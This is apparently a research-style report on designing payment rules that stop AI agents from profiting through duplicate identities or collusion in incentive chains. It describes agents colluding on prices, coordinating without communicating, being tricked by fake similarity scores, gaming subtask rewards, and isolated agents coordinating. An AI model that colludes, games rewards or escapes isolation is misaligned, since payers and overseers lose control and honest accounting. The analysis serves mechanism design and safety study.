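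Real agents, however, differ in more than their weights. A firm that rents the same model as its rival can add a line to the prompt telling its agent never to share a reward, and the agent will then act differently from its copy despite having identical weights. According to Kundu and colleagues, an exact copy needs the same base model, numerical precision, surrounding software and prompt, and agents rarely meet one in practice. In the model of Oesterheld and colleagues, the measurement covers the whole program, so it would detect the extra line. Rival firms would need a similar measurement that they both trust, which would require letting someone inspect their prompts.

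Merging on a chain also differs from the prisoner's dilemma because the participants move one after another. When Alice decides whether to pay Carol, she already has the answer. Even if she treats her choice as evidence about what Carol does, Carol has already acted, so Alice gains nothing by paying. Similarity can help only if Carol's agent can tell, before handing over the answer, that Alice's agent will pay, and knowing that the two agents would give the same answers to a questionnaire is poor evidence of that.

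### What models do when they believe they face a copy

*The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) tests the effect with a public goods game that two models play for 20 rounds. In each round, each model receives 10 points and decides how many to put into a common pot. The game multiplies the pot by 1.6 and splits it equally. A player who contributes a point gets 0.8 back, so it loses 0.2 points while the pair gains 0.6.

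In some games the instructions told the models they were playing another AI agent, and in others that they were playing themselves. The second claim was false, because GPT-4o was playing Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Maverick was playing Qwen3. Long and Teplica ran 100 games for each combination of instructions. They then repeated the experiment with reworded instructions, without asking for the models' reasoning or restating who the opponent was in every round. The table shows how much the average contribution changed when models were told they were playing themselves.

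| Model | Both told to favour the common good | Same, reworded | Both told to favour themselves | Same, reworded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | −2.3 | −0.5 | +3.0 | +0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.4 | −0.3 | +3.3 | +0.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.1 | +0.4 | +2.0 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3 | −2.8 | −0.1 | +2.6 | −0.6 |

The selfish instructions are closest to the situation of rival operators, and under the original wording they produced the result expected from the similarity argument. But the effect nearly disappeared in the second version, and models that already favoured the common good became less generous towards a supposed copy. In a third experiment, four real copies played together. Under selfish instructions, copies of Qwen3 contributed up to 2.5 points more when they knew who they were playing, copies of Llama 4 contributed less, and the other two models showed no significant change.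 Colluding firms couldn't rely on an effect this sensitive to wording.

Newer models respond more consistently when given an explicit measure of similarity. Kundu and colleagues told nine models to maximize their own points in the prisoner's dilemma, and gave them a score from 0 to 100 percent for how similar the other player's decision-making was to their own. Without the score or any other mention of similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. With the score, six of the nine always defected at 0 percent, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 percent, and always cooperated at 100 percent. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 percent of the time at a score of 80 percent, but never at 100 percent.

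In their written reasoning, the models mostly discussed their own points and rarely the total for both players. They seem to have cooperated because they thought it was in their interest, so the result is relevant to operators that want profits. Kundu and colleagues also cite an evaluation by Anthropic in which more capable models tended to view evidential decision theory more favourably. If this trend continues, future agents may be more willing to cooperate with their copies.

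However, the models were bad at judging whether a similarity score meant anything. Some cooperated even when the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B recognized such scores as noise, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100 percent. A firm could therefore use a fake score to get a rival's agent to hand over an answer, and then keep the reward. Firms that lose money this way have good reason to tell their agents to ignore claims of similarity.

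### Agreeing on a plan without talking

Even colluders who trust each other have to settle on the same plan, and shared weights help them do so. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked 16 models and 301 people to name things such as a city, a colour or a number. In one version, participants earned a reward only if they gave the same answer as an unseen partner. Two instances of the same model matched 72 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for pairs drawn from all the models and 31 percent for people. When asked for a number that would match, the models answered 1 almost 79 percent of the time.

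Most of this agreement did not depend on strategy. Instances of the same model gave the same answer 58 percent of the time even when they had no reason to match. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy raised the matching rate by less than 2 percentage points. Giving each instance the age, occupation and other traits of a different person lowered the rate, which supports the reply that different prompts make copies less alike.

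When the copies were rewarded for giving different answers, they did worse than people, giving the same answer 27 percent of the time compared with 4 percent for people. This could be a problem for a merger, because one participant has to report the answer while the others keep quiet. On a chain, though, the participants already have different positions, so a simple rule such as "whoever is closest to the payer reports" would be enough.

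None of these participants could gain by betraying a partner, so the study measures the ability to agree, not the willingness to collude. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (Potter, Eisape and colleagues, 2026) includes games with a conflict of interest, such as dividing a dollar. It compares 276 pairs of open-weight models (models anyone can download), including pairs of identical models, and measures how similarly the two models in each pair represent the same text internally. More similar pairs cooperated more. In a game where one model gives a one-word hint and the other guesses a secret word, the most similar pairs made about 66 percent more correct guesses than the least similar pairs. Similarity in the models' early layers mattered most, which suggests that similar models do better partly because they understand words in the same way.

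Agents may also be able to coordinate by communicating. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, found in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had coordinated.

### Rival operators that rent the same model

Price competition is the best-studied case of rivals using language models. Colluding on prices is easier than merging on a chain, because each firm keeps its own revenue and doesn't have to pay the others afterwards. If shared weights were enough for collusion, it should appear first in pricing.

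In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer found that pricing agents set prices above the competitive level without being told to collude, and that small changes in the prompt affected how far above it they went. Karten, Crow and Jin got very different results in *Agent Bazaar* (2026), which simulated 365 days of a market where five firms, all using the same model, sold an identical product. Each customer compared three firms and bought from the cheapest.

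Firms run by Gemini 3 Flash and GPT 5.4 undercut each other until they were selling at a loss, and 87 percent of the Gemini firms and 67 percent of the GPT firms went bankrupt. Firms run by Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept their prices at about 1.9 times the cost of the product, and none went bankrupt. The Claude firms weren't necessarily colluding, because they also had daily overheads to cover and their margins were thin. When customers could compare all five firms, most firms went bankrupt whichever model they used, even when told never to sell below cost.

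So firms that share a model can still ruin each other. The experiment compared one model with another but didn't compare shared models with mixed ones, so it doesn't isolate the effect of shared weights. It does show that the choice of model matters a great deal. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) also reports large differences between models. In its ten-round prisoner's dilemma games, Anthropic's models cooperated 69 to 72 percent of the time, and Google's models 8 to 57 percent.

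Rivals that rent the same model therefore share its habits, whether these favour price wars or high prices. With one change in training, the company that trained the model can make all the rivals' agents more or less inclined to collude. The payer can also rent the model, put it in Carol's position, and see whether it sells its answer. This test would help predict how the model behaves by default, but an operator could still change that behaviour with its own instructions.

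An incentive tree should not pay rivals as one participant just because they share a tool, though regulators have begun to worry about shared tools. Ballestero and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a US Department of Justice official, who argued that companies need to ask whether their AI tools make it easier to coordinate with competitors.

A gain from collusion also matters only if agents act on it. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) studied this in simulated markets that assign people to jobs or schools by their stated preferences. Some of the assignment rules are strategy-proof, meaning nobody can gain by misstating their preferences. Under two rules with comparable human data, models told the truth substantially more often than people had. But one of the two is not strategy-proof, and a third rule that is strategy-proof didn't always produce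 more honesty.

Agents may therefore pass up some profitable mergers. This gives a payer little protection, because the operator collects the money and can tell its agents to look for such mergers.

### Whether large groups are still hard to assemble

The case for the double geometric mechanism and the generalized contribution rule relied partly on large groups being hard to assemble. That defence is weaker if operators use AI agents, even when the operators are separate. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) lists collusion among the risks and points out that one coordinating agent can contact every participant directly, and that copies of one model may have fewer conflicts within the group.

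Group size still matters for cooperation based on similarity. Kundu and colleagues proved that if every pair among n players has similarity b, a player loses at most a fraction 1 − b^(n−1) of the range of possible payoffs, relative to the best common strategy. With b at 90 percent, this upper bound is 10 percent for two players and 61 percent for ten, though actual losses may be much smaller. The theory predicts full cooperation in both their two-player and three-player games once b is above 1/2, but the models cooperated much less in threes than in pairs. Under the double geometric mechanism, groups of three gain by merging and pairs do not, so the weaker cooperation in threes slightly favours the mechanism.

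Larger groups also need more enforcement, because when separately owned identities merge into one, every operator but one has to wait for its share. Two operators waiting for payment are enough for a profitable merger under the double geometric mechanism, while the generalized contribution rule with α = 1/2 requires three. If a program divides the reward automatically, the operators don't have to trust each other, and a large group is only slightly harder to hold together than a small one. The main remaining obstacle would then be private information about costs.

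A payer in an open market therefore shouldn't count on groups of three or four being rare, even if every agent belongs to a different firm. The fixed-total geometric mechanism doesn't depend on this assumption, although it still rewards duplicates.

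## What a copy costs

The fixed-total geometric mechanism rewards duplicates, and Nath and colleagues defended it by pointing out that fake identities cost something in practice. In the impossibility proof, extra identities are free. An operator that adds a duplicate to a chain may have to pay both to register the identity and to run a copy behind it. Registering the identity is usually much cheaper than running the copy.

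### Registering an identity

On a blockchain, the main cost of registering is the network's transaction fee, which varies with demand and with the blockchain. Zhang and colleagues found that registering one agent with AgentValve, their payment system for agents, costs about 2.5 to 12.5 cents on Ethereum at the network prices they assume. Registering an agent under the ERC-8004 standard cost 1 to 5 dollars on Ethereum in February 2026 and 1 to 5 cents on Base, a cheaper network, according to *How to Register an AI Agent on ERC-8004* (2026), a guide from RNWY, a company that offers such registrations.

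Accounts on ordinary websites cost about as little. Many sites require a phone number, and sellers offer to receive the confirmation message for a fake account. The University of Cambridge runs an index of what these sellers charge. The Star's *How much does an army of bots cost?* (2025) cites average prices from the index of 8 cents for Facebook and 12 cents for Amazon. Bluewin's *What does a bot army cost?* lists WhatsApp as the most expensive, at $1.02.

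None of these fees pays for a working agent. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined all 173,473 agents registered under ERC-8004 on three blockchains up to May 2026. Only 3, 4 and 15 percent of the agents on the respective blockchains had a valid registration file that listed at least one service. One Ethereum transaction registered 182 agents.

A payer could require identities to have a good reputation, but this would add very little to the cost of a copy. Xiong and colleagues found that a single top rating could lift the median rated agent's score above 90 out of 100. Submitting a rating cost 0.3 to 5.5 cents, and the reviewer didn't need to have used the agent.

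### Running a copy

Model providers charge by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of 8 dollars per million tokens that the model reads and 40 dollars per million that it writes. OpenAI charges 10 and 50 dollars for GPT-6 Astra, but only 10 and 50 cents for the small GPT-6 Luna. For a copy that reads 100,000 tokens and writes 10,000, the standard prices work out as follows:

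| Model | Cost of the job |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.015 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $0.30 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $1.20 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $1.50 |

Running a thousand copies of Fable 5.2 on jobs of this size would cost 1,200 dollars, but registering a thousand identities at AgentValve's rates would cost 25 to 125 dollars. A payer who wants duplicates to be expensive therefore has to check that each identity belongs to a working copy. Even then, a duplicate costs only as much as the cheapest model that passes the check. If the check is a simple question, GPT-6 Luna can answer it for a fraction of a cent.

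Later copies can also be cheaper than the first, because Anthropic charges only 20 cents per million tokens for text that the model has recently processed and stored. If a second copy of Fable 5.2 starts from the same 100,000 tokens and can use the stored version, its job costs 42 cents instead of $1.20.

### When merging saves the cost

The published versions of the theorem leave out costs, so we derive the results in this part and the next two ourselves by adding a cost c for each identity to the two inequalities.

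Suppose first that participants who merge save the cost of every copy they remove. This is the case if they agree on the merger before registering or running anything. A participant's net reward is then

y(j,n) = x(j,n) − c

Someone who splits into m+1 identities pays c for each, and a group that merges into one identity pays c once. Both conditions therefore compare sums of net rewards, just as the original ones compared sums of rewards. The same proof shows that y is zero or less for everyone between the first identity and the solver, so the theorem still holds for rewards net of cost.

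For example, suppose c is 1 dollar and the payer offers Alice, Bob and Carol 2 dollars each. Each nets 1 dollar, as in the original example without costs, so a rule that deters splits still makes merging profitable for the three. At best, the payer can cover Bob's costs and use a two-headed mechanism for the rest, which again gives Bob no reason to pass the task on.

### When merged participants still bear their costs

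Now suppose that each participant has already run a copy by the time they discuss a merger. The money is spent whether they report as three or as one, so only the splitting condition changes:

x(j,n) ≥ x(j,n+1) + x(j+1,n+1) − c

Applying it twice, as in the original proof, involves three splits and therefore subtracts c three times:

x(j,n) ≥ x(j,n+2) + 2x(j+1,n+2) + x(j+2,n+2) − 3c

Collusion-proofness still requires that x(j,n) be no more than the sum of the three rewards, each counted once. Together, the two conditions give

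x(j+1,n+2) ≤ 3c

The middle identity can now earn up to 3c before costs, or 2c after them. If copies are free, the limit returns to zero.

This offers little escape from the theorem if a duplicate costs far less than a real participant's work, because c is the cost of the duplicate. If the payer checks only registrations, a duplicate costs 2.5 to 12.5 cents at AgentValve's rates, so the middle identity can earn at most 7.5 to 37.5 cents. An operator in that position whose agent did a 1.20-dollar job on Fable 5.2 would lose money.

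Longer chains are more restrictive. Repeated splits again introduce the weights from Pascal's triangle, and the whole chain can merge at no extra cost to its members. On a chain of ten where everyone at least covers their costs, the fifth participant can net at most about 7 percent of c. A cost per identity therefore allows a useful profit only on short chains.

### Reimbursing each identity

The simplest way to use a cost is to charge a high registration fee. A fee of 1,000 dollars would make the balloon scheme Sybil-proof, because no extra identity earns more than that. But honest participants would pay it too, so Alice, who earns 250 dollars on a chain of four, would lose 750 dollars by taking part.

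The payer can avoid this by reimbursing each identity exactly c and adding a bonus from the double geometric mechanism:

x(j,n) = c + (1−α)^(j−1) α^(n−j) δ, with δ ≤ 2c

The reimbursement cancels the cost of a duplicate, and the bonus is already Sybil-proof. Two participants who merge get the same bonus as before but lose one reimbursement. Three or more who merge lose at least 2c in reimbursements, and their bonus rises by less than δ, which is at most 2c. So no merger is profitable, and everyone on the chain earns more than their costs.

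With c = 1, δ = 2 and α = 1/3, the amounts are:

| Arrangement | Received | Costs | Net |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One participant, one identity | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| One participant, two identities | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| One participant, three identities | 4.56 | 3 | 1.56 |
| Three participants, three identities | 4.56 | 3 | 1.56 |
| Three participants posing as one | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Limiting δ to 2c prevents profitable mergers for every α, but some values of α allow a higher limit. With α = 1/3, the payer could raise δ to 6.48c before any merger became profitable, and mergers of five would be the first to do so.

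One of the rule's serious weaknesses is that the payer's bill grows with the length of the chain. In this example, a chain of ten costs the payer 10.10, and 10 of that is reimbursement, so recruiters earn almost nothing beyond their costs.

The payer may also fund copies that do nothing useful. A lone solver nets 2 with or without a duplicate, but the duplicate raises what the payer spends from 3 to 4. If the payer reimbursed only 0.9 per identity, the solver would earn less with a duplicate, and everyone on an honest chain of three would still profit. On a chain of five, though, the first participant's bonus is only 0.02, so that participant would lose money.

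Reimbursing too much is worse than reimbursing too little. If a copy costs 0.9 and the payer reimburses 1, each extra identity brings in 0.1 more than it costs. A solver with a hundred identities would net about 10 instead of 2.1. The error can be much larger if the payer reimburses every identity at the cost of a job on Fable 5.2 and an operator fills the chain with cheaper copies of GPT-6 Luna.

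### Does metered compute reveal the true cost?

A payer who doesn't want to guess c could ask for a bill, since providers already measure usage precisely. OpenAI, for example, charges separate rates for new input tokens, cached input tokens and output tokens, plus any other fees.

The token count alone doesn't show what the operator paid. For GPT-6.2 Astra and three other models, OpenAI takes 30 percent off eligible requests that can wait up to two hours and 40 percent off those that can wait up to eight. If the payer reimburses a duplicate's job at the standard price of $1 and the operator accepts a wait of up to eight hours, the operator keeps 40 cents. An operator that runs an open-weight model on its own machines pays no provider, and one more copy may cost it little more than electricity.

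Reimbursing the actual bill would remove this profit, but it would also remove the protection against mergers, which depends on a merged group losing reimbursements. If Alice, Bob and Carol can put all their usage on one bill, they recover their full costs of 3 and collect the lone solver's bonus of 2. They receive 5 as one identity, compared with 4.56 as three.

The payer could reimburse the actual bill up to a cap of c per identity. This works if every honest participant's costs are exactly c. An operator whose job costs more than c could get around the cap by splitting the work between two identities. Three participants with very cheap jobs could also merge into one identity and still keep their joint bill under the cap.

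A bill can be accurate even if the payer didn't need the computing. An operator can have a duplicate write 10,000 tokens of nonsense, and the provider will charge the normal price for them. Metering can therefore show that a copy ran, but the payer would have to judge the copy's output to know whether it was worth paying for.

### Sharing a prize among costly identities

Mazorra Roig and Della Penna (2023), in *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms*, study identities with a cost in a simpler setting, where unordered participants split a prize. They point out that most work on mechanism design in effect assumes an infinite cost by not letting anyone pose as two people, while most work on false names assumes a cost of zero.

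In their example, the payer divides a prize of 10 equally among all identities, and each identity costs 0.1. If three others have one identity each, a participant nets 2.4 with one identity and 3.8 with two. The most profitable number is 14, which nets about 6.8. Each identity would have to cost 1.5, or 15 percent of the prize, to deter the participant from adding a second.

If all four participants reason this way, Mazorra Roig and Della Penna's formula gives an equilibrium with 18 or 19 identities each. Together, the participants then spend about three quarters of the prize on identities. A lower cost per identity wouldn't reduce this waste, because participants would create proportionally more of them.

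Any rule that is Sybil-proof when identities are free remains so when they cost something. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna therefore look for the most generous rule that is Sybil-proof at every cost, however small. With n identities and a prize of R, this rule pays each identity R/2^(n−1), so four participants get 1.25 each from a prize of 10. The double geometric mechanism's payments approach these amounts as α approaches 1/2.

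A payer who knows what an identity costs can pay honest participants more. If each identity costs 1, the payer can offer 10 to one participant, 5 each to two, 3 each to three and 2 each to four, and participants still gain nothing by adding duplicates. Four honest participants then net 1 each, compared with 0.25 under the rule that has to work whatever an identity costs.

### Buying extra votes

Costs help much more in voting. *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting* (Wagman and Conitzer, 2008) considers a choice between two options where each person's first vote is free and each extra vote costs c. Each voter values getting their preferred option at 1. When extra votes are free, the best rule that deters them must decide by coin toss unless everybody agrees, even if the count is 100 to 1.

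With a positive cost, the best rule still follows a unanimous vote. Otherwise, it picks the leading option A with probability

min{1, 1/2 + c(x_A − x_B)}

where x_A and x_B are the numbers of votes. At c = 0.15, a lead of one vote gives a probability of 0.65, and a lead of four makes the result certain. An extra vote raises the probability by at most c, so it is never worth more than it costs. In a large electorate, very close results are rare, and the chance that the rule picks the majority's choice approaches 1. In a later paper, Wagman and Conitzer (2014), in *False-name-proof voting with costs over two alternatives*, extended the analysis to arbitrary costs.

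This works only if voters act separately. At two votes each, two supporters of A can split the 0.15 cost of one more vote, so each pays 0.075 and gains 0.15. Wagman and Conitzer's best rule against such groups has to give each vote much less influence. If c is 0.1 and each option has between a third and two thirds of the support, the rule picks the minority's choice at least 40 percent of the time in a very large electorate.

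The same trick fails under the reimbursement rule for chains. An extra vote for A benefits everyone who prefers A, but a reward paid to Carol is not also paid to Bob. If Bob and Carol add a duplicate, the reimbursement covers its cost but their combined bonus falls. A small cost protects a vote better as the electorate grows, but on a chain it leaves less profit for the people in the middle as the chain gets longer.

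## Paying for measured work instead of position

A path mechanism pays for a place in the chain, so an extra identity can earn money without doing any work. A payer who can judge what each identity produced could pay for that output instead. Lv and Moscibroda's model of incentive trees covers this case.

### Trees with measured contributions

In the model of Lv and Moscibroda, each participant makes a contribution that the payer can measure, such as money spent, data uploaded or tasks completed. The payer knows every contribution and who recruited whom, and spends at most a fraction Φ of the total contribution on rewards. If three agents do work worth 10, 20 and 30 dollars and Φ is 0.5, their rewards can total at most 30 dollars.

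Measuring the work isn't enough to stop Sybil attacks, since the geometric mechanism still rewards chains of duplicates. Lv and Moscibroda therefore define two kinds of protection.

Fixed-work Sybil-proofness means that an operator never earns more for the same work by dividing it among several identities. If one identity earns 0.7 for 2 units of work, two identities that do 1 unit each can earn at most 0.7 in total.

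Generalized Sybil-proofness also covers operators who do more work when they add identities. Lv and Moscibroda define profit as reward minus contribution. Under this property, an operator who does 1 unit of work under one identity must not be able to raise its profit by adding a second identity that does another unit. The customers in Emek and colleagues' paper who bought a second product to get a second identity attempted this kind of attack.

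Fixed-work Sybil-proofness covers only comparisons between arrangements with the same total contribution. A second working copy usually adds to the operator's total, so copies that do real work fall under the generalized property instead.

### Why generalized protection rules out profit

Lv and Moscibroda prove that no rule can satisfy all three of the following conditions:

- The subtree constraint, under which a participant's reward depends only on their own contribution and the tree below them.
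- Profitable opportunity, which means that anyone who contributes could end up with a profit if the right people joined below them, even through a single direct recruit.
- Generalized Sybil-proofness.

The proof takes the argument about a customer with a single direct recruit and extends it to contributions of any size. Suppose Alice contributes 10 dollars and earns 12 with Bob as her only direct recruit. If Bob contributes another 10 dollars through a second identity directly above his first, the second identity must also earn 12 dollars, and the first still earns what it did before. Bob gains 2 dollars, which violates generalized Sybil-proofness.

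The paper's formal definition of profitable opportunity has a small error. It requires only that the reward be at least as large as the contribution, but the proof requires the reward to be larger. A rule that refunds every contribution in full satisfies all three conditions as written, though nobody profits under it.

The theorem also equates contribution with cost, which is a bigger problem for AI agents. This makes sense for customers, whose contribution is the money they spend, but not for work. Suppose a copy uses 1.20 dollars of compute to do work worth 10 dollars, and the payer gives the operator 5 dollars for it. The operator has lost 5 dollars by Lv and Moscibroda's definition, but it has actually made 3.80 dollars, and the payer has received work worth 5 dollars more than it paid.

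The proof still works if real costs replace contributions, but its conclusion is then less worrying. It shows that if Alice can profit by working, Bob can profit by adding another identity that works. A payer who wants more work done should be happy with that. It would be a problem only if Bob earned more by doing the extra work under the second identity than under the first, and fixed-work Sybil-proofness already prevents this.

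Another of Lv and Moscibroda's rules shows how much the generalized property forbids. It multiplies each participant's work by a geometric sum of all the work in their tree, including their own, so dividing the work among identities makes the product smaller. For contributions up to a limit μ, the reward is

R(u) = (λ/μ) · C(u) · Σ a^depth · b · C(v) + φ · C(u)

where the sum runs over u and everyone below u. The rule treats anyone who contributes more than μ as a chain of smaller contributors, which keeps it within budget.

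When μ = 1, λ = 0.3, a = 0.5, b = 0.4 and φ = 0.1, a participant with 20 recruits who each contribute 1 unit gets a reward of 0.68 and a profit of 0.18 for contributing half a unit. Contributing a full unit raises the reward to 1.42 and the profit to 0.42. The higher profit violates generalized Sybil-proofness, even though the participant has only one identity and has just done more work.

Lv and Moscibroda have good reason to care about the generalized property, because an operator's extra profit may come at the expense of its recruiters.

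### A rule that is neutral along a chain

Let x be a participant's own work and y the total work of everyone below. One of the rules that Lv and Moscibroda propose is

R(x,y) = Φx + θ ln((1+y) / (1+x+y))

The logarithm is negative, so it is a deduction from the full rate Φ that shrinks as recruits do more work. With Φ = 0.5 and θ = 0.3, someone who does 1 unit of work earns 0.292 without recruits, 0.378 with 1 unit of work below them and 0.471 with 9 units. Everyone who works earns between 0.2 and 0.5 per unit, and the reward never reaches 0.5, however many people join.

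None of Lv and Moscibroda's eight properties concerns mergers, but the formula makes them easy to check. Suppose one participant does x₁ units of work and has a single recruit, who does x₂ units and has y units below. Their rewards are

Φx₁ + θ ln((1+x₂+y) / (1+x₁+x₂+y))

Φx₂ + θ ln((1+y) / (1+x₂+y))

When we add the two, the term 1+x₂+y cancels:

Φ(x₁+x₂) + θ ln((1+y) / (1+x₁+x₂+y))

This equals what one identity would earn for all of the work. The same cancellation works for longer chains. As long as the chain has no side branches, participants gain nothing by splitting into several identities or merging into one, and everyone who works is paid.

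No path mechanism can do this because, in the path theorem, a false account earns as much as a real recruit in the same position. When payment is for measured work, an account earns only in proportion to work that someone has done, so a lone solver who splits into several accounts has to divide the same work among them.

The neutrality fails for siblings, meaning participants with the same recruiter. The table shows what two participants earn if each does 1 unit of work and nobody is below them.

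| Arrangement | Rewards | Total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One recruited the other | 0.378 and 0.292 | 0.670 |
| Both pose as one identity | 0.670 | 0.670 |
| Siblings | 0.292 and 0.292 | 0.584 |

Two siblings therefore gain 0.086 by merging. They can gain the same amount by pretending that one recruited the other, because 0.086 is also what the first would have earned for recruiting the second. The gain from merging grows with the number of siblings, and ten siblings earn 2.92 separately but 4.28 as one identity, which is 47 percent more.

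This matters for AI agents because all the subagents that a lead agent starts directly are siblings. In Anthropic's hosted service, subagents can't start their own subagents, so they are all siblings.

The rule also pays nothing to a participant who only recruits, because the reward is zero when x is zero. Alice, who never looked for a balloon, would have earned nothing. A lead agent that only directs others would also earn nothing, unless the payer counts direction as work.

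Paying agents for the number of solutions they submit could badly undervalue a lead agent. *SwarmResearch* (2026) describes a system in which a lead agent guides subagents through open-ended optimization problems. With a budget of $50 per task, the system beat another multi-agent system on 10 of 15 tasks and tied on 2. In a stripped-down version, the lead can't write instructions and only chooses which earlier solution each subagent should build on, so a payer who counted submitted solutions would credit it with nothing.

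### Only a flat rate is neutral for siblings too

Suppose a payer wants a rule based only on x and y under which neither siblings nor members of a chain can change their total by splitting or merging. Take siblings without recruits first. Their separate rewards must add up to what one identity would earn for the same work:

R(x₁+x₂, 0) = R(x₁, 0) + R(x₂, 0)

Multiplying the work by any whole number must therefore multiply the reward by the same number. Since rewards can't be negative, the reward must be R(x, 0) = rx for some fixed rate r.

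Now put one of the participants above the other. The one on top must earn whatever the merged identity would earn, minus what the other earns:

R(x₁, x₂) = r(x₁+x₂) − rx₂ = rx₁

The recruit's work has dropped out. Each participant earns r per unit of their own work and nothing for recruiting.

Even a rule that uses the shape of the tree must pay a flat rate r for work if it meets the subtree constraint. If everyone in a branch can pose as one identity without changing the branch's total reward, that total must be r times the branch's total work. Alice's own reward is the total for her branch minus the totals for the branches below her, which leaves r times her own work. Chen and colleagues' proportional rule for Bitcoin miners also pays a flat rate.

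An operator that starts its own copies doesn't need a recruiting reward, because it already receives everything they earn. If the rate is 50 cents per dollar of work, a copy that uses 1.20 dollars of compute to do work worth 4 dollars earns the operator 2 dollars, a profit of 80 cents. If the work were worth only 2 dollars, the operator would lose 20 cents, so it wouldn't start the copy.

That second copy would still have been worth running, since it costs 1.20 dollars and produces 2 dollars of value. The payer could get the work done by raising the rate to 70 cents, which would leave the operator with 20 cents and the payer with 60. A recruiting reward would do the same thing less directly.

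The lack of a recruiting reward does matter between separate operators. Under a flat rate, Alice's firm has no reason to tell Bob's firm about work it knows Bob could do. Alice could hire Bob privately, submit his work as her own and keep a commission, with no bonus or penalty under the flat rate. But this arrangement lasts only until Bob finds out who the payer is and offers to work for them directly.

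### When copies do the same work

A payer who offers a flat rate assumes that contributions add up. If two copies review the same program and find the same bug, the payer pays twice for one discovery by rewarding both reports.

Copies' work is especially likely to overlap. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) measured how similar agents' outputs were as teams grew. Redundancy increased with team size at all four levels of diversity and was lower at the more diverse levels. Giving agents different personas made their outputs less alike and improved their results. The similarity measure was crude, but the results fit Ballestero and colleagues' finding that instances of one model often give the same answer without trying to match.

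The payer could instead divide the value of the joint result according to the Shapley value, which averages each account's contribution over all orders of arrival. In Burnat and Davidson's example, a provider gained by splitting data that the payer needed in full. *A Marketplace for Data* (2018) shows that a seller can also gain by duplicating data. Two sellers offer identical data for a forecast, and either dataset alone gives the buyer the whole improvement. Whoever arrives first contributes everything and the other nothing, so each gets 1/2 on average. If seller A opens a second account with the same data, A holds two of the three accounts, each equally likely to arrive first, and gets 2/3. With k accounts against B's one, A gets k/(k+1), which is 90 percent for nine accounts.

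The paper's remedy is to reduce each Shapley share by a penalty for similarity:

payment = Shapley share × e^(−λ · similarity to the other accounts)

An identical dataset adds 1 to the similarity. The smallest λ that removes the gain from duplicates is ln 2. At that value, each additional account with the same data halves an account's payment.

Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020) proved in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* that, in any task with diminishing returns, each further duplicate under the Shapley value either raises its owner's total pay or leaves it unchanged. As duplicates are added, the total approaches what the owner's input would be worth alone. They recommend other ways to average contributions. One is the Banzhaf value, which gives equal weight to every possible group of other accounts. Under it, one duplicate leaves the owner's pay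 unchanged, and k duplicates multiply it by (k+1)/2^k. Their "Robust Shapley value" gives less weight to contributions to small groups, where duplicates gain the most.

The table applies these rules to the two sellers, with λ = ln 2 for the similarity penalty. Each entry gives A's pay and then B's, as percentages of the forecast's value.

| A's accounts | Shapley | Similarity penalty | Banzhaf | Robust Shapley |
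| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50 and 50 | 25 and 25 | 50 and 50 | 50 and 50 |
| 2 | 67 and 33 | 17 and 8 | 50 and 25 | 33 and 17 |
| 3 | 75 and 25 | 9 and 3 | 38 and 13 | 25 and 8 |

All three alternatives stop A from profiting, but A's duplicates still hurt B. Under the Banzhaf value, A can halve B's pay with one duplicate at no cost to itself, and firms that compete elsewhere might well do this. Falconer, Kazempour and Pinson (2023), in *Towards Replication-Robust Analytics Markets*, make the same complaint about the similarity penalty and add that it leaves some revenue unallocated. In the example, the penalty leaves half the value unpaid even when both sellers are honest.

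*A Marketplace for Data* proves that if sellers are anonymous, a payment rule that resists duplicates must sometimes pay out less than the full value. Suppose two identical sellers, A and B, each receive half of the value. If A adds a duplicate account, the payer has to treat all three accounts alike, so a full payout gives each a third and raises A's share to two thirds.

A similarity penalty can also backfire when the payer wants a second opinion. Two rival agents that check a calculation independently and reach the same answer would both lose money for agreeing.

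Han and colleagues' rules don't rely on detecting similarity, so they are harder to exploit with small changes. If an altered duplicate adds at most ε to a group that already contains another version of it, altering k duplicates and the original earns at most (k+1)ε more than plain duplication would. The leave-one-out rule, which pays each account the value that would be lost without it, is also safe against duplicates. But it would pay neither honest seller, because either could replace the other.

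Falconer and colleagues change how the market estimates a forecast when some of the data is missing. Existing markets replace the missing data with values that the remaining data make likely, so a duplicate can be credited for information in the original. Their version ignores the relationship between the missing and remaining data, and they prove that it resists duplicates, even from sellers who only want to hurt a rival. They developed it for regression, where a formula combines the data series, which doesn't describe agents that write software.

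Every rule based on average contributions also requires knowing how well the job would have gone without certain participants. More than a million different groups can be formed from 20 agents. A data market can sample some of the orders in which participants could arrive and refit its forecast each time, but a payer with a team of agents might have to run the whole job again without one of them.

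### Rewarding a lead agent for starting subagents

The rewards that Kimi's developers used to train their lead agent raise the same measurement problem. *Kimi K2.5* gives the full training score as

λ₁ · (parallel running) + λ₂ · (finished subtasks) + (quality of the result)

The first two terms encouraged the lead to start subagents and give them subtasks they could finish, but neither measured whether that work contributed to the result. A lead could score well on both by handing out many easy, unnecessary subtasks.

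This is presumably why the developers phased both terms out. By the end of training, the lead had learned to use subagents, and the developers no longer had to reward that separately. A payer in an open market can't phase out its payments this way if new operators keep arriving.

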